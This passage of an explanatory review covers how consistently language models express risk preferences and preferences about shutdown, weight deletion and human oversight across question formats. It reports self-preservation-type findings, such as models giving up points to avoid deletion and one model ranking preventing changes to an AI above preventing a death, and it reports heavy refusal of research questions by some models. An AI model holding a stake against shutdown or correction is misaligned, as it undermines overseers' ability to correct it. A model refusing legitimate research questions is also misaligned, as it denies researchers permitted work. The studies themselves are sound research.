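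When a model answers with a risk category, readers cannot see the threshold it used. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026), for example, compares a model with intensive care specialists on patients who had suffered a brain haemorrhage, some of whom later developed a dangerous loss of blood flow to the brain. Among the patients who developed this complication, the model wrongly labelled fewer "low risk" than the specialists did. But it also used the label less often for patients who stayed well, which meant more false alarms. The model was no better than the specialists at telling the two groups apart and was just more cautious about using the label.

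If two formats rank the cases in the same order, a researcher can correct for the difference by choosing a new threshold that flags the same share of cases. Ties can prevent an exact match. In the income example, no threshold on the stated numbers can flag only the two highest earners, because Cal has the same score as they do. With a list of seven phrases, there are only six places to split the cases into two groups.

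Adjusting the threshold cannot fully correct for a change in the order of cases by risk. Kim and Kang found such changes even between two ways of reading risk from the token probabilities of the same answers. A threshold that works well with one prompt may therefore flag different cases with another, even if the total number of flags stays the same.

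## Do models take the same gambles when asked to choose, rate or name a price?

Researchers can use medical records to show that a risk estimate was too high, but no record can show whether a model should prefer 9 tokens for certain to an even chance of 20. They can only check whether the model treats the gamble the same way each time. Several recent models are almost perfectly consistent when the odds and prizes are simple numbers. They are less predictable when the gamble comes with a story, and their answers about prices often contradict each other.

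### Finding a certainty equivalent

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities used the choice game to measure certainty equivalents. The model chooses between a sure amount of play-money tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens and a 50% chance of winning nothing. The sure amount ranges from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one, and the model faces each of these eleven choices 50 times.

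Most models take the gamble when the sure amount is small and the sure amount when it is large. To find the switching point, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the share of sure choices:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*β*₀ + *β*₁*x*))).

Here *x* is the sure amount, and the certainty equivalent is the value of *x* at which the curve crosses 50%, which is −*β*₀/*β*₁. Suppose a model always gambles when the sure amount is 7 tokens or fewer and never gambles when it is 10 or more. In between, it takes a sure 8 tokens in 20% of 50 trials and a sure 9 tokens in 80% of 50. Its certainty equivalent is about 8.5 tokens. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so the model gives up about 1.5 tokens on average to avoid the risk.

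This method is robust to noise. If a model errs equally often in both directions, the curve flattens but still crosses 50% at the same place. O'Donoghue and colleagues rely on a similar idea in their tests on people, that someone with a stable preference and ordinary noise should favour the same option more than half the time, whether choosing or valuing.

The method is less precise than its decimals suggest. A risk-neutral model, which cares only about the average payoff, should choose the gamble over a sure 9 tokens and take a sure 11 instead of the gamble, but it has no reason to prefer either option at 10. If it always takes the sure 10, the fitted switching point is about 9.5, which Mikaelson and colleagues treat as perfect risk neutrality. A slightly cautious model that values the gamble at 9.1 would make the same eleven choices. The 95% interval for a model that switches this sharply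 runs from 9.02 to 9.98, so the test can miss caution in a model that values the gamble at almost a tenth below its expected value.

### One choice in three answer formats

Mikaelson and colleagues had the models answer as multiple choice, as JSON or in free form. They calculated each model's certainty equivalent in each format and subtracted the lowest from the highest. They did the same for the order of the options, for showing the eleven sure amounts together or in separate conversations, for 37 versions of the wording and layout, and for 31 versions of an added sentence, such as a remark that it is a Tuesday.

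These are the results for four leading models, in tokens:

| Model | Variation between repeats | Answer format | Option order | Together or separate | Wording and layout | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.431 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.860 | 0.907 |

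Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models. All the figures are spreads, so larger numbers mean less stable answers. The paper's text mistakenly describes Opus 5 as much more stable than the other models.

Opus 5's spread of 0.431 tokens between answer formats is about 4% of the gamble's expected value. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because the variation of 0.312 tokens between repeats is for single repeats, and averaging over 50 reduces the uncertainty to about 0.312/√50, or 0.04 tokens. Still, the answer format affected Opus 5's answers less than anything else the researchers changed about the prompt.

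The spread can be zero even when the format changes a model's underlying valuation. If a model switches sharply between 9 and 10 in every format, for example, its valuation could move from 9.1 to 9.9 and the spread would still be zero. In the last two columns, the researchers also left out the 20% of versions that varied most, so a zero there means that at least 80% of the versions agreed.

A more basic limit is that the model chooses between two options in all three formats, which differ only in how it writes down its choice. It never rates the gamble or names a price for it.

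The experiment comes closest to asking for a price when it shows all the sure amounts together. Economists call this a multiple price list and consider it a way to elicit a valuation, because the point where someone switches shows what the gamble is worth to them. According to O'Donoghue and colleagues, earlier experiments usually found that people were more cautious when making a choice separately than when making the same choice within a list. Early OpenAI models showed the same pattern, with certainty equivalents closer to 10 when they saw the amounts together. Showing the amounts together made no difference for three of the four recent models, but it made the largest difference of all for Opus 5, at 1.459 tokens.

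### Why newer models give steadier answers

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. The certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. The smaller models changed less steadily, with GPT-4.1 mini slightly risk-seeking at 10.02 and GPT-5.4 nano quite cautious at 7.06. By GPT-5.6, every size was within half a token of risk neutrality. Over the same generations, the models mostly became less sensitive to answer format, option order and the other changes, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones.

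The researchers suggest that both trends arise because newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and choose whichever option is higher. A 50% chance of 20 has an expected value of 10 whether the model answers in a JSON object or a sentence. As evidence, they note that early models came closer to risk neutrality when they could write out their reasoning first or see all the sure amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier.

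Models can also give steady answers without calculating expected value. In some of the researchers' stories, the bad outcome had a stated, drastic consequence, such as a bridge closing. Models were cautious in these stories, and rewording them moved the certainty equivalent by only 1% to 6% of the range between the best and worst outcomes. The shift was 15% to 24% in stories where the bad outcome was just less of something, such as revenue. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that answers are steady when the situation points to one clear rule, whatever that rule is.

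The older models weren't bad at arithmetic either. The researchers had two other models classify 13,538 replies in which a model had chosen the option with the lower expected value. Most of the tested models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies (the exceptions were GPT-5.6 at 62%, GPT-4o at 52% and Llama 3.3 at 31%), and the stated value was rarely wrong. The older models more often chose based on the story instead of the expected value. Even among replies that followed the expected value, the share that ignored the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its choice, but this evidence suggests that older and newer models differ more in which considerations they act on than in how well they do arithmetic.

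### Where expected value stops deciding

If newer models maximised expected value, larger sums wouldn't make them more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The prompt stated the expected value, so the models didn't have to calculate it.

GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble's expected value was $10, but at $10 million it valued the gamble at about 8% less than its expected value. The discount grew from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 would therefore accept about $7.6 million for certain in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Such caution may be sensible, since the second $5 million is worth less to most people than the first. But a researcher who had tested GPT-5.6 Sol or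 Gemini only on the 20-token gamble would not have predicted their discounts at $10 million.

A model's certainty equivalent can also depend on who receives the winnings. Kimi K3's for the token gamble was 9.60 when it played for itself and 7.76 when it decided for a human. Opus 5's fell from 9.10 to 7.98, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.50. The models were prompted to estimate what the human would want, so the extra caution may reflect their predictions about people rather than their own attitudes to risk.

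Most models also stayed close to expected value in thirteen realistic stories. Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini were strongly cautious in only one, about a pension fund for public school teachers. In one version, Opus 5 preferred a sure return of 6% a year to an even chance of 12% or 2%. It noted that the gamble averaged 7%, but argued that the fund had fixed obligations and that a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them, a difference the expected return doesn't reflect.

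The next model in that line, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers excluded it from the main analysis. In a story about how many decisions an AI system may make without human review, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Dropping the refusals would have left answers almost entirely from the version with the sure option first.

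By contrast, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse rather than risk-neutral, though the degree varied between companies. The models chose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary. A typical choice was between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and one of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to reply with a single token, such as A or B.

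The lack of room to calculate in a single token can't explain the caution, because the prompt gave the expected returns and a risk-neutral model only had to pick the larger one. The financial setting is a more likely reason, since the pension story made even GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini cautious. Stating the standard deviation may also suggest to a model that it should affect the choice.

Buchanan and Foster found that a model could prefer an option more or less strongly when they moved it to another position or added a third, clearly worse option. The model's order of preference was fairly stable, so these shifts changed its choices only when two options were nearly equal. Huang found the same pattern with moral dilemmas, where a bias appeared only in close calls. In the token game, the choice is close only when the sure amount is near 10.

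### Two ways to price a flight

Unlike these experiments, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name prices. It did so in two ways, using flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Each prompt described a customer, such as a traveller who mainly wants a low fare. One question asked for the most this customer would pay for an item. The other showed two items with their listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the customer to be indifferent between them.

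Suppose flight A costs $360 and flight B costs $420. (These figures and the answers are invented.) The model says that the traveller would pay at most $400 for A and $480 for B. Buying A would therefore leave the traveller $40 better off, and buying B $60 better off. B's price could rise by the difference before the two flights were equally attractive:

(480 − 420) − (400 − 360) = $20.

If the model answers the direct question with $50, its answer differs from this by $30, or about 8% of the average listed price. If it answers −$10, meaning that B would have to become cheaper, the two methods recommend different flights. When the listed prices are equal, the two maximum prices should differ by exactly the amount that makes the traveller indifferent between the flights.

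Ford and colleagues made 48 such comparisons for each of six models and asked every question 15 times. They also looked for the set of dollar values that best fitted all of a model's answers, and measured the typical error that remained:

| Model | Significant departures, out of 48 | Opposite recommendations, out of 48 | Remaining error, flights | Remaining error, apartments | Remaining error, hotels |
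|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 | 6 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 | 4 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | 1 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 | 2 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 5 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 | 1 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The errors are percentages of the average listed price. A perfectly consistent model would show only two or three significant departures by chance, so every model failed the test. Clear reversals of the recommendation were much rarer. Qwen had the fewest significant departures but the largest errors for flights and hotels, so its answers were probably noisier rather than more consistent.

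The hotel errors are not directly comparable with the others. There were only three kinds of room, so the researchers could adjust only three values to fit 23 questions. For flights, they could adjust 19 values to fit 38 questions, which can hide much more of the disagreement.

Models were sometimes inconsistent even when the question stayed the same. Ford and colleagues compared two offers directly, then compared them through an intermediate offer and added the two price changes. The sum differed significantly from the direct result in 6% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. Every model was inconsistent more often when the question changed.

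Every answer in this experiment is a dollar amount, so it doesn't test answer formats either. But it does show that two prices can disagree even when the format is the same. A model might base its maximum price on what such flights usually cost, and its answer to the comparison on what an hour of travel is worth.

The test also assumes that a dollar matters equally to the customer however much they have already spent. A renter who can't spend more than $2,000 might give that as the maximum for each of two good apartments and still think the larger one is worth $200 more. The test would count those answers as a contradiction, although the renter's preferences make sense. The prompts mention budgets only loosely, so budget limits probably explain some of the departures in the apartment questions and fewer in the others. Ford and colleagues also had no human answers to the same questions, and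 people might fail the test too.

Researchers can infer prices from a model's choices instead of asking for them. If a view raises the model's chance of choosing a hotel room by as much as a $30 discount does, the implied price of the view is $30. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) used this method and found that the estimated prices varied widely when the prompt was paraphrased, and that smaller models often strongly favoured the option in one position. So prices inferred from choices are not necessarily more reliable than prices a model names.

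### Self-descriptions, ratings and actions

In an older study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) compared two answer formats. They asked 30 models from 2023 whether they were risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, then gave each model an imaginary $10 and asked how much it would invest in an asset with an even chance of doubling the money or losing it all. Average investments ranged from $0.71 to the full $10. Models that described themselves as risk-loving invested about $1.55 more than the others, and the relationship remained when the stakes were 10 or 50 times higher.

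The self-descriptions therefore contained some information about the investments. But a relationship across 30 models can have many exceptions, so it doesn't show that any one model was consistent. The researchers had also excluded many small models that always repeated the last option, which removed some of the least consistent ones. The investment neither gains nor loses money on average, so a risk-neutral model would be indifferent between investing $0, $5 and $10. A small investment could therefore come from caution or from an arbitrary choice.

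The training experiment in the same study is better evidence of a link between how a model describes its attitude to risk and how much it invests. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers that had nothing to do with investing. Afterwards, it described itself as risk-averse 98% of the time and invested less.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared danger ratings with decisions. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through hidden wind, judged how urgently patients needed care, and divided money among three assets. In each task, they rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision. The researchers sorted the decisions into five categories, from cautious to aggressive, and fitted a curve predicting the category from the danger rating. They used the curve's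 average height as the measure of a respondent's risk attitude. This measure distinguishes respondents who see little danger from those who see the danger and accept it.

Five of the six models had the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive model with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The match among the other five is unlikely to be chance, even though it leaves out the one model that doesn't fit. If the orders were random, five models chosen in advance would match across all three tasks once in 14,400 times, and any five of the six would match at most once in 2,400 times.

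The tasks required different kinds of answers: moves on a grid, an urgency level from 1 to 5, and percentages of a portfolio. The order of the models stayed the same across these formats, but the subject changed along with the format, and each task used only one format. No model steered the drone by choosing from a list of strategies, for instance. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the answer format changed Grok 4's behavior.

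An unchanged order also doesn't show that the models' attitudes to risk stayed the same, since all of them could become more cautious in one format and keep their places. In the drone and investment tasks, the five categories came from grouping the participants' decisions, so a "3" in one task doesn't mean the same degree of caution as a "3" in the other. Ranking the models by how strongly they reacted to an increase in danger also gave different orders across tasks.

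Standard tests of preferences about other people seem to predict behaviour in other tasks less well. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave models 15 such tests of how much weight they give to their own gains, other people's gains, equality and the environment. The results did not consistently predict the models' choices in three games about sharing costs and resources, though estimates from one game did help to predict behaviour in another. Games also involve planning and guesses about the other player, so a poor prediction doesn't necessarily mean that the preference changed.

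### How steady choices can conflict with steady prices

A model can pass every stability test in the token game and still contradict its choices when it names a price. Suppose a model values the 20-token gamble as in the earlier example of preference reversals, by raising the chance of winning to the power *a* and multiplying by the prize. When it names a price, *a* is 1, so its price is always 20 × 0.5 = 10 tokens. When it chooses, it gives the odds more weight and *a* is 1.2, so the gamble is worth 20 × 0.5^1.2, or about 8.7 tokens. It would therefore choose a sure 9 tokens over the gamble in all 50 trials, whether in multiple choice, JSON or free form. Its spread between formats would be zero, yet it would not sell the gamble for 9 tokens.

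To reveal this conflict, a researcher would have to ask the same model for both a choice and a price for the same gamble. Repeating or rewording the choice can't reveal it as long as the model keeps using the same weights.

If the explanation by Mikaelson and colleagues is right, newer models should pass that test when the gamble consists only of numbers. They would price the gamble at its expected value of 10, choose it over a sure 9, and choose a sure 11 over it. The pension fund is a harder case because a model choosing for the fund may consider its promises to retirees, while a model pricing the same investment may just calculate the average return. Models' choices and prices could therefore conflict for the pension fund even if they agree for the numerical gamble.

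## How much of a measured preference about shutdown or oversight comes from the question?

A model choosing between a sure 9 tokens and an even chance of 20 can calculate which is worth more, but no such calculation exists for choosing between being shut down and losing some computing power. Researchers ask models about outcomes like these to learn whether they might resist human control. Some also study AI welfare, which asks whether models have interests that people should respect. Their findings so far conflict.

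### Four studies that disagree

The strongest claim for stable preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, the study whose ranking of countries Khan and colleagues questioned. It used 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or an asteroid hitting Earth, and 23 models. Each question described two outcomes and required the answer "A" or "B". The researchers then estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning how much the model values it, while allowing that value to vary from one answer to the next. If outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*ₓ and a standard deviation *σ*ₓ, the chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

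P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a lead of 1 and both standard deviations at 1, the model picks *x* about 76% of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. The utilities also stayed much the same when the researchers changed the language, the spelling or the option labels, but every version still forced a choice between two outcomes.

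Some choices depended on the order of the options. For example, when offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. But it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, so "A" probably meant it had no strong preference at $3,000.

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, used a game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3, earns that many points, and is told to earn as many as possible. In the prompt, picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain", rated from 1 to 10 or described in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". This series of increasing pain levels is an intensity ramp, and the level at which a model stops picking 3 is its switch point.

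The numeric and verbal ramps gave different results. GPT-4o mostly gave up the point once the pain was high enough on the numeric ramp, but showed no clear switch on the verbal one. Llama 3.1 405B's choices changed with the numbers but not with the words. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but always accepted "excruciating" pain, so it may have misunderstood that word. Keeling and colleagues did not compare effect sizes because the ramps had different numbers of levels.

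*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) kept the game but replaced pain with shutdown, deletion, human oversight, restricted capabilities or reduced computing power. A sixth version offered free time for picking 2. Of the 48 combinations of eight models and six versions, only five (10.4%) met the study's standard for coherent preferences, and 26 (54.2%) showed no trade-off.

That standard is strict, because a model counted as coherent only if its share of point-maximising answers moved in one direction at every step of the ramp. GPT-4o's share changed by 90 percentage points as restrictions on its capabilities became more severe, but the study rated this a "weak" trade-off because the change was not steady. With 50 answers per level, a share near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so chance alone can produce a small reversal. A rating of "no trade-off" doesn't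 imply incoherence. Claude Opus 4.1 took the points at every level of shutdown, which is consistent with following the instruction to maximise them. It gave them up only for deletion, and did so at every level above zero.

In the fourth study, *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) kept the forced choice but varied the task around it. Five models compared 50 outcomes with no particular task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But the ratio between two outcomes' utilities varied more. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because noise alone would produce a gap between the largest and smallest of five estimates.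 Some of the changes still matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, and in none when it was writing a news article.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues call choices coherent if one noisy ranking predicts them, while Mikaelson and colleagues require a steady response to each threat. The high rank correlation in Trhlik and colleagues' study also supports a stable general order. But the studies can't show what causes the remaining differences, because any two differ in their models and outcomes as well as their questioning methods. The choice of models is unlikely to explain everything, since three of the four studies included GPT-4o.

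### One set of outcomes, five instruments

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, held the outcomes and models fixed and changed only the instrument. The study covers 15 outcomes, including shutdown, deletion of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), human oversight, criticism and memory across conversations. Eight models faced each outcome through five instruments, five times each:

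- **Forced choice:** The model picks one of two described outcomes, in the wording of Mazeika and colleagues.
- **Numeric ramp:** The model plays the points game, with the outcome's intensity given as a number.
- **Verbal ramp:** The game is the same, but words describe the intensity.
- **Exchange rate:** The model states how much of one outcome is worth as much as another.
- **Self-prediction:** The model predicts which of two outcomes it is about to choose.

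The result matters for company policy because, as Hung notes, Anthropic has committed to questioning its models before it retires them and to publishing their answers.

The five instruments produce scores in different units, so Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to the same average and spread. An analysis of variance then divided the remaining variation into parts. For example, GPT might score oversight higher than Gemini does, relative to each model's other scores. If this difference appears on every instrument, it adds to the model-by-outcome part, but if it appears on the forced choice and reverses on the ramps, it adds to the part that depends on model, outcome and instrument together.

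| Part | What it measures | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Some outcomes score higher for all models on all instruments | 0.1883 |
| Instrument by outcome | An instrument raises or lowers an outcome's score for all models | 0.3124 |
| Model by outcome | A model differs from the others on an outcome, on all instruments | 0.0279 |
| Model by instrument by outcome | A model differs from the others on an outcome, but only on some instruments | 0.1963 |
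| Repeats | The same question gets different answers | 0.3279 |

Two of these parts describe lasting differences between models. Hung's measure of instrument dependence is the share of those differences that changes with the instrument:

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876.

In a small dataset, instrument dependence would be above zero even if the instrument made no difference, partly because some instruments are less precise than others. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size, in which each model had one fixed set of preferences that determined its scores on all five instruments. Instrument dependence averaged 0.278 in these simulations and was below 0.365 in 95% of them. The value in the real data is far higher than this kind of noise would produce.

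### Why more instruments help more than more repeats

Like Huang, Hung calculated a generalisability coefficient, here the share of variance that would recur with five new instruments and five repeats of each. The stable part stays at 0.0279. Averaging over five instruments divides the instrument-dependent part by 5, and averaging over 25 scores divides the variation between repeats by 25:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348.

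With one instrument used once, nothing averages out, and the coefficient is only 0.051. The table shows how it changes with the design:

| Instruments | Repeats of each | Scores per outcome | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.516 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.810 |

Going from 25 to 50 scores adds only 0.03 to the coefficient if the researcher repeats the same five instruments, but 0.17 if the researcher uses ten instruments. Repeats reduce only the last term in the formula, while each new instrument reduces the last two. However many times a researcher repeats a single instrument, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.1963), or 0.124.

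Hung applies the figure of 0.051 to the published studies because each used a single kind of instrument. That figure is a little low for them, since they asked their questions many times. Mikaelson and colleagues collected 50 answers at each level of the ramp, and 50 repeats of one instrument would give a coefficient of 0.121, still far below the 0.80 usually required for decisions about individual cases. By Hung's formula, reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments with five repeats of each.

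All these figures concern how models *differ from one another*. Hung also describes 0.348 as the reliability of the order in which a model ranks the 15 outcomes, but the formula leaves out the part of that order that all models share. For a researcher who studies only one model, the shared part belongs to the result, and the instrument-by-outcome part is an additional source of error:

(0.1883 + 0.0279) / (0.1883 + 0.0279 + (0.3124 + 0.1963)/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.65.

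The same calculation gives 0.21 for one instrument used once. A model's own ranking is therefore easier to reproduce than its differences from other models, although a single instrument measures both poorly.

### Human oversight and weight deletion

Hung also calculated a coefficient for each outcome. These are some of the results:

| Outcome | Stable differences between models | Differences that change with the instrument | Coefficient |
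|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.894 |
| Criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.769 |
| Properties of a successor model | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.746 |
| Shutdown | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.305 |
| Restricted capabilities | 0.018 | 0.226 | 0.234 |
| Memory across conversations | 0.000 | 0.188 | 0.000 |
| Weight deletion | 0.000 | 0.683 | 0.000 |

Human oversight was the only outcome to reach a coefficient of 0.80. Models that were more accepting of oversight than the others on some instruments were usually more accepting on the rest. The coefficient doesn't show whether the models welcome or resent oversight. It also comes from only five models and is the highest of 15 results, so a repeat of the study might well give a lower figure.

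For weight deletion, Hung found no stable difference between the models. Which model seemed to mind deletion most depended heavily on how Hung asked, and deletion had the largest instrument-dependent differences in the table. The coefficient would also be zero if every model put deletion last on every instrument. "Models dislike deletion" would then be a very reliable finding, but there would be no instrument-dependent differences.

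Shutdown is closer to deletion than to oversight. A model that objects to shutdown more than its competitors do on one instrument may well not do so on another.

### Refusals and missing models

The share of usable replies also depended on the instrument. It was 92.3% on the verbal ramp but 71.9% when the models had to state an exchange rate, and 8.6% of the exchange-rate replies were refusals. A refusal rate measured with one instrument is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

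Hung's analysis needs a score for every combination of model, instrument, outcome and repeat. Three models had gaps and dropped out:

- Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions, and 63.3% of its replies were usable. All its usable exchange rates were exactly zero, which left no differences between outcomes to analyse.
- Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that another company fine-tuned, gave usable replies only 37.1% of the time. Many of the others ran into the length limit.
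- Llama 3.1 70B itself gave 91.1% usable replies, still too few for a complete set.

The 0.876 figure therefore covers only GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It excludes Claude, although Anthropic's policies are a large part of why the question matters. Models that object to this kind of question are also more likely to drop out, so the remaining five may not be typical.

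Hung kept Gemini in the analysis although 96% of its exchange rates were zero. Rescaling such data is risky because it stretches the few nonzero rates until they vary as much as the scores from an instrument that the model answered seriously. This could make the instruments appear to disagree more than they do, but it can't explain the main result. Instrument dependence stayed at 0.784 or higher when Hung left out any one model, and at 0.813 or higher when Hung left out any one instrument.

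Rescaling can also hide an effect of the instrument. It gives every model the same average score on every instrument, so it removes any tendency to be more reluctant about *all* the outcomes in one format, such as the general lean towards "no" studied by Lu and colleagues and by Huang.

### Do the instruments measure the same thing?

Hung compared the instruments by averaging each outcome's score over all eight models. Forced choice and self-prediction ordered the outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numeric ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. With 15 outcomes, neither of these correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero.

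So the five instruments behave more like three. This makes the estimate of 38 instruments uncertain, because it assumes that each new instrument is an independent draw from all possible instruments. Adding 33 more variations on the forced choice would do little to show whether a preference holds under other kinds of instruments.

Two of the correlations were negative, although Hung had set up all the scores so that a higher number meant more willingness to accept the outcome. Both involve the verbal ramp, the only instrument for which Hung had to write new wording for favourable outcomes, so some of its scores may be reversed. It is unlikely that all of them are, because correcting that would turn the verbal ramp's correlation of 0.86 with the numeric ramp into −0.86. An error that affects only a few outcomes is harder to rule out. Leaving out the verbal ramp would still not bring instrument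 dependence close to the 0.365 from the simulations.

More seriously, a ramp and a forced choice test different things. The forced choice tests which of two outcomes the model prefers, while the ramp tests whether an outcome is bad enough to justify disobeying an instruction to maximise points. An obedient model might take the points at every level of shutdown and still prefer almost anything else to being shut down. Its scores would then differ even though its preferences were consistent, just as an agent can call damage "unlikely" and still refuse to run the command.

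For the same reason, 0.876 does not measure the effect of the answer format alone. Both ramps require a single digit, and self-prediction concerns the same kind of choice as the forced choice. When Hung switched between these two groups, the task, wording and scoring also changed. The result shows that a preference measured with one instrument may not appear with another, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from answering with a letter instead of a number.

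Different ways of measuring preferences can also give consistent results. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found reliable correlations between some Anthropic models' stated preferences and their choices in a virtual environment. Hung planned a behavioural task but did not build one.

### Rating and choosing in the same situation

A closer test of the answer format would ask about the same options in the same situation and change only how the model responds. This is roughly what Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, did with 5,144 situations, 3,000 of them from AIRiskDilemmas. They studied 35 configurations, each a particular model with fixed settings, through four interfaces:

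- The model rates each possible response on its own by choosing one of six phrases.
- It chooses between two responses, which appear in both orders.
- It writes its own answer.
- It chooses between its own answer and the supplied ones.

If ratings and choices express the same preference, a model should choose the response it rated higher. Chetvergov and colleagues scored each choice 1 if the model chose the higher-rated response, 0 if it chose the lower-rated one and 0.5 if the two ratings were equal. Among the 17 configurations with enough usable answers, the median score was about 0.73, compared with the 0.5 expected if ratings and choices were unrelated. Ties pull the score towards 0.5, so it may understate how consistent the models were.

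The researchers count the relationship as established for only ten of the 17 configurations. All 17 scored above 0.5 in all four sets of situations, so none showed the opposite relationship. The other seven each failed at least one of the study's other requirements, such as those for the share of readable answers and statistical significance.

Chetvergov and colleagues also inferred how strongly each model's answers expressed ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. The ranking of the values in the ratings had a median correlation of 0.73 with their ranking in the choices. Correlations with the models' written answers were lower, at 0.43 for ratings and 0.50 for choices. The values inferred from written answers also depended on which program scored the text, which may partly explain the lower correlations. On average, conformity and benevolence ranked highest in the ratings, while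 self-direction and conformity ranked highest in the choices.

This looks like much better agreement than Hung found, but the two figures of 0.73 can't be compared with Hung's 0.876 because they include preferences that all the models share, which Hung's measure leaves out. The questions are also more alike. A rating and a choice about the same two responses both measure which one the model considers more appropriate, while Hung's ramp adds a goal that may override the preference. Format still had a smaller effect. The order of the options affected the choices of all 18 configurations with enough data for that test, though the lean towards one position was at most about 16 percentage points and usually much smaller.

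### More than one ranking in the same model

A model's answers can also conflict when the way of asking stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues treated such conflicts as noise around a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that assumption on seven open models with forced choices about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms.

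If a model's choices come from a single ranking plus independent noise, they must obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than sampling noise would allow. In one set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, gpt-oss-20b chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete. Significant violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed.

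A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such a cycle. Suppose a model uses one of these three rankings at random each time it answers:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

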